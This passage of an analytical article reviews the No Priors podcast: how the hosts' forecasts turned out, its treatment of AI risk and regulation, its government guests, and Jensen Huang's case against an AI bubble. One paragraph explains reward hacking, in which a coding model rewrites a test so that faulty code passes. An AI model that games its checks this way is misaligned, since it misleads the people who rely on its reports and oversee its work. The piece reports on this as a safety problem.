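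Gil accepts that most of today's AI companies could fail. He said that about 900 companies went public in 1999 and 2000, and that only a dozen or two of all those that listed during the internet boom still matter. He knew of at least one start-up that had raised money at a valuation of $1 billion, 500 times its revenue of $2 million. In the same episode he complained of "a month of kind of bullshit hype", including claims that agents were already choosing the software that companies buy. He is very optimistic about the technology over ten years but much less so about the average company, a view close to what many people mean when they call AI a bubble.

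### How the forecasts turned out

The hosts made two sets of annual predictions, on 7 February and 19 December 2025. The first set is in the episode *DeepSeek, Deep Research, and 2025 Predictions with Sarah and Elad* (2025). The official notes and an automatic digest on the site Castbox summarize each forecast in a few words, without attribution to either host. The title of the second episode lists foundation models, IPOs (initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange) and robotics.

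| Date | Published wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | "the rise of vertical AI applications" | Right |
| February 2025 | "progress in self-driving technology" | Right |
| February 2025 | "early developments in AI agents" | Right |
| February 2025 | "reasoning breakthroughs" | Right |
| February 2025 | "market consolidation" | Too vague to score |
| February 2025 | "robotics" | Too vague to score |
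| December 2025 | "IPOs" | Large ones followed, but the title gives no direction |

Guo's revenue and usage figures from 2025 are enough to count the forecast about vertical applications as right. These are products for one industry, like those of Harvey and OpenEvidence. Foundation Capital reported that Waymo's self-driving cars had become a common sight in San Francisco and that Waymo planned to quadruple its service area. By December 2025, agents had improved enough for Karpathy to hand most of his coding to them.

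The forecast about reasoning was the most impressive. In 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the leading university programming contest, one more than the best human team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. AI made even greater progress after the forecast's deadline. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

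Guo also suggested in 2025 that the reasoning behind success in mathematics could help with molecules. The evidence for this is less clear. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents had found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that a biologist who had worked with a Copenhagen team called the system essentially the same as the team's unpublished finding, which the team had shared with Claude.

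"Market consolidation" could mean mergers, fewer serious competitors or a larger share for the leader. Windsurf's sale fits the first of these, but a prediction that the leader's share would grow was wrong for AI models in 2025. Foundation Capital found that Google, Anthropic and openly available models all took share that year, leaving OpenAI ahead but no longer the default choice. The "robotics" prediction can't be checked because it doesn't include a specific achievement.

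Very large listings did come in 2026, the year of the IPO forecast. In May, Conviction released an episode on the chipmaker Cerebras's "$63 Billion IPO". On 19 November, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest offering on record, and it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Gil reportedly holds stakes in both companies. A forecast naming either company, with a date or a price, would have been much stronger evidence of foresight than a general expectation of listings.

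In February 2026, Gil gave a more precise forecast, taken from public projections, that the labs would take three to five years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. By the end of November, OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of roughly $50 billion. But that rate had barely changed in two months, as *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). Gil also forecast that technology would make up 15 to 30 percent of the US economy in 2035, a wide range that can't be tested for years.

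Four correct forecasts are weak evidence of the hosts' skill. Predictions worded with "rise" and "progress" would fit almost any year in a growing industry. If each forecast had an 80 percent chance of coming true anyway, someone with no special insight would get all four right about two times in five. Foundation Capital's author also expected robotaxis to do well in 2025. Testing the hosts' skill would require dozens of forecasts with numbers, deadlines and probabilities, so that listeners could check whether events the hosts called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time.

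## How does the show treat AI risk and regulation?

*No Priors* discusses AI risk, and the guests in its two main episodes on the subject had time to develop an argument. But the show is friendlier to people who want AI built quickly. Most of its government guests hold that view, and judging by his remarks, Gil does too.

AI risk came up in the show's first year. In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on the podcast for working on safety before AI systems become dangerous. He also explained Superalignment, OpenAI's project to keep control of systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI broke up the project's team six months later.

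### Hendrycks on superintelligence and national security

On 5 March 2025 Guo, without Gil, interviewed Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He also advised the AI companies xAI and Scale AI, according to the notes for No Priors' *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence* (2025). He had just published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Its premise, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, is that developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain) is "inescapably" a matter of national security.

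The argument is that rivals have good reason to stop whichever country is ahead from building superintelligence. That country could gain a military advantage that nobody can match, and if it lost control of the system, other countries would suffer too. Rivals could spy on the project, sabotage it with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. A government that understands this should expect a race for dominance to fail, so it has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither side would survive.

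Deterrence may not work for AI as it has for nuclear weapons, partly because it is harder to know when to act. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but a data centre training a dangerous system looks much like one training an ordinary chatbot. A nervous government could strike too early, and a rival could hide its project or spread it over many sites.

Nearly 26 of the episode's 36 minutes covered national security, including the use of AI as a weapon, immigration rules for researchers and the security of AI chips. Safety work inside the large labs took up less than two minutes. This emphasis probably came from the guest, Hendrycks, as much as from Guo, since he presented the paper in similar terms two weeks later to the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*).

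The last part of the interview was about tests of AI models. Hendrycks helped create one of the hardest, Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. The best model scored 8 percent when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic's best public model had scored 74.2 percent with tools, the company reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

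Guo and Gil later included their conversation with Hendrycks among a few of their favourites of the year in No Priors' *The Best of 2025 (So Far) with Sarah Guo and Elad Gil* (2025).

### Mann on superintelligence by 2028

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared on the show on 12 June 2025, shortly after the company released its Claude 4 models. The notes for the episode, *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?*, link to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps build a better one. Progress could then speed up sharply, because the supply of researchers would no longer depend on how many people a lab can hire.

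In an interview on another podcast that July, transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann put the chance of "some kind of super intelligence" by about 2028 at 50 percent. His colleague Jack Clark made a forecast in May 2026 that is easier to check. He gave odds of more than 60 percent that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The forecasts are compatible but different, since an AI could train a slightly better successor without either being superintelligent.

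Mann discussed reward hacking, a safety problem that arises from how labs train models. A lab rewards a model for results, and the model may find a way to collect the reward without doing the work. For example, a coding model might rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes. This is a nuisance in a code editor but more serious when an agent controls a whole computer. According to the episode notes, Anthropic is racing to solve safety before it deploys agents of that kind.

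Anthropic uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model writes several answers, an AI judge compares them against written principles, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This is much cheaper than paying people to rate every answer, but the new model can learn any mistake the judge makes repeatedly. Mann and the hosts also discussed Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, under which the company tests models for dangerous abilities and strengthens its protections as those abilities grow. The company sets the thresholds itself and can change them, which is the weakness of such a policy.

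In No Priors' listing, the chapters on safety, alignment and scaling policy run from 27:02 to 35:08, about eight minutes of a 41-minute episode. That is a substantial share for a conversation that also covered a new product.

### Which officials have appeared

The five episodes with US officials were mostly about competition, whether between companies or between countries. Conviction's episode list has them as follows.

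| Date | Guest | Administration | Subject in the title | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2024 | Lina Khan | Biden | Mergers, AI acquisitions and non-competes | 26 min |
| 31 July 2025 | Sriram Krishnan | Trump | A plan to dominate the "full AI stack" | 36 min |
| 28 August 2025 | Jacob Helberg | Trump | The US economy in the "superintelligence century" | 40 min |
| 15 January 2026 | Emil Michael | Trump | AI and the future of warfare | 44 min |
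| 14 May 2026 | Jacob Helberg | Trump | "Pax Silica" and US technology strategy | 38 min |

Khan's policies threatened the hosts' own business more than any other guest's. As head of the Federal Trade Commission, she closely examined big technology companies' purchases and partnerships, and investors in start-ups often get their money back when a large company buys one. Her position on non-competes, contract terms that stop employees from leaving for a rival, suited investors better. The commission had tried to ban most non-competes, which would have made it easier for young companies to hire, but a federal court had blocked the ban that August.

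Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, appeared eight days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan mainly aims to remove regulations that slow AI down, speed up data centre construction, and sell allies a complete set of American technology, from chips to applications. It also encourages open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Safety is a smaller part of the plan, though it includes government testing of the most capable models for national security risks.

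Helberg's second interview was about Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. Michael, a former Uber executive, is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Krishnan and Helberg also came to government from the technology industry, Krishnan from the venture capital firm a16z and Helberg from the software company Palantir. In September 2025 the show released an interview on the geopolitics of AI with Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and by then a private investor.

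No episode title between June 2024 and July 2026 names a member of Congress, a state legislator, a European regulator or the head of a government body that tests AI models. Also missing are the people who wrote the Biden administration's AI safety rules, since Khan enforced competition law, and campaigners who want frontier development to stop. Even Hendrycks's paper argues for managing the race between states and against a moratorium. Listeners have therefore heard the officials in charge of building AI faster argue for it, but haven't heard anyone who has written or enforced binding safety rules argue for those rules.

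### Jensen Huang's case against a bubble

The best evidence of how the hosts themselves think about risk is their interview with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, on 8 January 2026. The automatic transcript of No Priors' *Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026) identifies speakers only by number and is missing some lines. One speaker cites his team's analysis of GPT-4 prices, which was Gil's, and the speaker who reads the closing message is almost certainly Guo.

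Guo asked Huang whether AI was in a bubble, joking that her investor friends would not forgive her if she didn't. The previous September, Roytburg (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang doesn’t care about Sam Altman’s AI hype fears* that the heads of OpenAI and Meta had begun to concede that warnings of a bubble might be partly true, while Huang dismissed them. On *No Priors*, Huang summarized the usual argument for a bubble as $12 billion of revenue against hundreds of billions of dollars of construction, and called it too simplistic.

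Huang first replied that NVIDIA's growth doesn't depend only on chatbots. Ordinary processors no longer improve fast enough, so companies are moving data processing, scientific simulation and older kinds of machine learning to chips like NVIDIA's. He said NVIDIA would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini did not exist. He added that its business in self-driving vehicles was approaching $10 billion and that financial trading was one of its fastest-growing markets.

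Huang then turned to demand for computing capacity. He believed OpenAI's revenue would double if it had twice as much, and challenged the hosts to name a start-up or university researcher who had enough. He also estimated the market from the top down, assuming that 2 percent of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion, or $2 trillion, goes to research and development. Drug companies that once spent their research budgets on laboratories now build supercomputers, and he expected other industries to follow.

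The first argument is the strongest, but investors valued NVIDIA at more than $4 trillion, so a value of hundreds of billions would still have been an enormous fall. The shortage of capacity is weaker evidence than Huang suggested, because bubbles produce shortages too. Investors' money pays for purchases that customers' money could not support, and many of the start-ups "dying for capacity" were spending venture capital. The $2 trillion includes the salaries of scientists whom a supercomputer does not replace, so it is an upper limit on the market.

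Neither host pressed him on these points, and both supported them. Gil mentioned a study, which he thought came from MIT, that found most companies' AI projects weren't very useful. He suggested that the companies had not given the tools enough time or reorganised their work around them. Guo pointed to sales at Harvey and Sierra as evidence that companies were buying AI. Both are in Conviction's portfolio, but nobody mentions this at that point in the transcript, so a listener might have taken them for neutral examples.

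### Huang and the hosts on "doomers"

Gil raised AI risk himself. He found it odd that the people pushing AI forward were often the most pessimistic about it, and asked, "Why would you do both at once?" Anthropic's founders are well known for answering that powerful AI is coming anyway and cautious people should be among those building it. That answer can seem self-serving, but it does explain why they do both. Mann said in the July 2025 interview that he and his colleagues left OpenAI because they felt safety was not the top priority there.

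Huang first discussed jobs, distinguishing a job's tasks from its purpose. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists unnecessary. Huang said that AI had spread through radiology but the number of radiologists had grown, because their purpose is to diagnose disease, and reading scans is only one of their tasks. Faster reading lets a hospital treat more patients and hire more doctors. This argument works where people want much more of a service than they can get. Huang accepted that a programmer whose whole purpose is to write code to order might lose the job to AI.

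Huang was more dismissive of what he called "God AI", a single system that masters human language, genes, proteins and physics. He thought it might arrive on a "biblical" timescale and that no company believed it was close. Seven months earlier, the same hosts had interviewed Mann for an episode titled with a question about whether superintelligence would come by 2028. Huang's God AI may be a more demanding idea than Mann's superintelligence, but the forecasts differ enough to be worth asking about, and neither host does so in the transcript.

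Huang also argued that governments could do nothing about God AI, since it would work around any policy. People who worry about AI risk often share that premise but conclude that the rules have to come before the system exists.

Huang argued that to be safe, a product must first work as advertised. He said that two years of fast progress had made AI more accurate and useful, and that a slowdown would have delayed those improvements. He also argued that cheap AI would be safer because millions of AI systems could monitor each one. Reliability is part of safety, as his example of anti-lock brakes shows, but it does not help when the product works perfectly and the user is malicious. Monitoring is more promising, but if the monitors are similar models with similar training, they may miss the same things.

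Huang then questioned the motives of the "CEOs" and "PhDs" who describe catastrophes to governments. Gil asked if this was regulatory capture, in which established companies seek rules that keep out new competitors. Huang said he couldn't guess their intentions, but he called these people "deeply conflicted" and said companies should not ask governments to regulate other companies.

The suspicion is reasonable, since a large lab can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. But Huang has a commercial interest too, because a slowdown would reduce NVIDIA's sales, and neither host pointed this out. He told them that he spends a lot of time educating policymakers and working on export controls, the rules that limit which chips NVIDIA can sell to China, and he praised the Trump administration's policy on them. Gil's own interests are mixed, because he has reportedly invested in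 Anthropic, a lab whose identity, as Axios put it, is "wrapped around warning the world about AI risk".

Near the end, Gil quoted a friend as saying that "doomers are the people who sound smart at dinner parties" while optimists move humanity forward, and said he thought this was very true. Huang replied that doomers were saying many sensible things, but he complained about the balance, saying that 90 percent of the messages were about the end of the world. He gave no source for that figure.

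The hosts sometimes made Huang defend his position on other subjects, but on risk they mostly supplied him with further arguments. Gil put it to him that the richest labs might outspend everyone else as costs fell, that established companies might win in robotics as they had in self-driving cars, and that China had shut out American internet companies while taking American manufacturing jobs.

*Business Insider* reported Huang's remarks on doomers, and the technology site Slashdot shared the story in *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). According to Slashdot, an NVIDIA spokesperson declined to elaborate. One reader joked that Huang meant "It's not helpful to me to deny me more money", which is a fair point about his motives but doesn't address his arguments. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* also covers his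 frustration with doomers' influence in Washington.

### What the hosts think

In the Huang interview, Gil grouped mass unemployment, God AI and calls to restrict open models as "extremes" that don't follow logically, at least not "anytime soon". He expects new technology to change which jobs matter but increase the number of jobs overall. His qualification about time leaves open the possibility of serious danger later, which makes the forecast of superintelligence by 2028 central to the disagreement. If Mann's odds are even roughly right, that danger could be only a few years away.

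Guo said less about catastrophe. She thought policymakers worried too much about AI replacing existing work and overlooked how much demand goes unmet, for example in health care. She raised one argument against open models with Huang, that a country should not give away its "crown jewel" to foreign rivals, but then described his answer for him. Neither of them mentioned the other main argument, that a developer cannot take back a model once it has released it for download, and users can strip out its safeguards.

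How fast AI should advance became an urgent question again in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and proposed a law for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that November. *No Priors* did not give the dispute a host-only episode between 18 September and 19 November, as all eleven episodes in that period were interviews.

### Is the show one-sided?

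A critic could say that *No Priors* promotes faster AI development. The four Trump administration interviews and the treatment of Huang support this, as does the fact that only one guest in two years came from a safety organisation. Risk can also be absent where it would seem natural to discuss it. In June 2026 the hosts spent 56 minutes with Mark Zuckerberg, Priscilla Chan and Alex Rives of the research institute Biohub, which was releasing an open-source tool for designing proteins and antibodies. Researchers have long worried that such tools could help someone design a toxin. The episode's 20 chapter titles in Conviction's feed include side effects and "putting the tech in individual hands", but not misuse.

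The show has hosted people who worry about AI, so the strongest version of the charge against it, that it shuts them out, is wrong. Hendrycks had a whole episode, Mann spent a fifth of his on safety, and Khan came on to explain policies that many investors hated.

Defenders can reply that the show is about building companies, so it need not give regulators equal time. Its feed lists it under technology, entrepreneurship and science, and advertises conversations with engineers, researchers and founders. Listeners who want long debates about catastrophe can find them on other podcasts.

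This is a good defence of the guest list, since a specialist show has to leave most things out, but it works less well for the Huang interview, where Gil raised the doomers himself and suggested they had a discreditable motive. The hosts also promise to ask how far away AGI is and how society will change, and the answers depend partly on whether the warnings are right. They can ask a chipmaker hard questions about competition, so they could also have asked Huang what evidence would make him worry, without making the show about safety.
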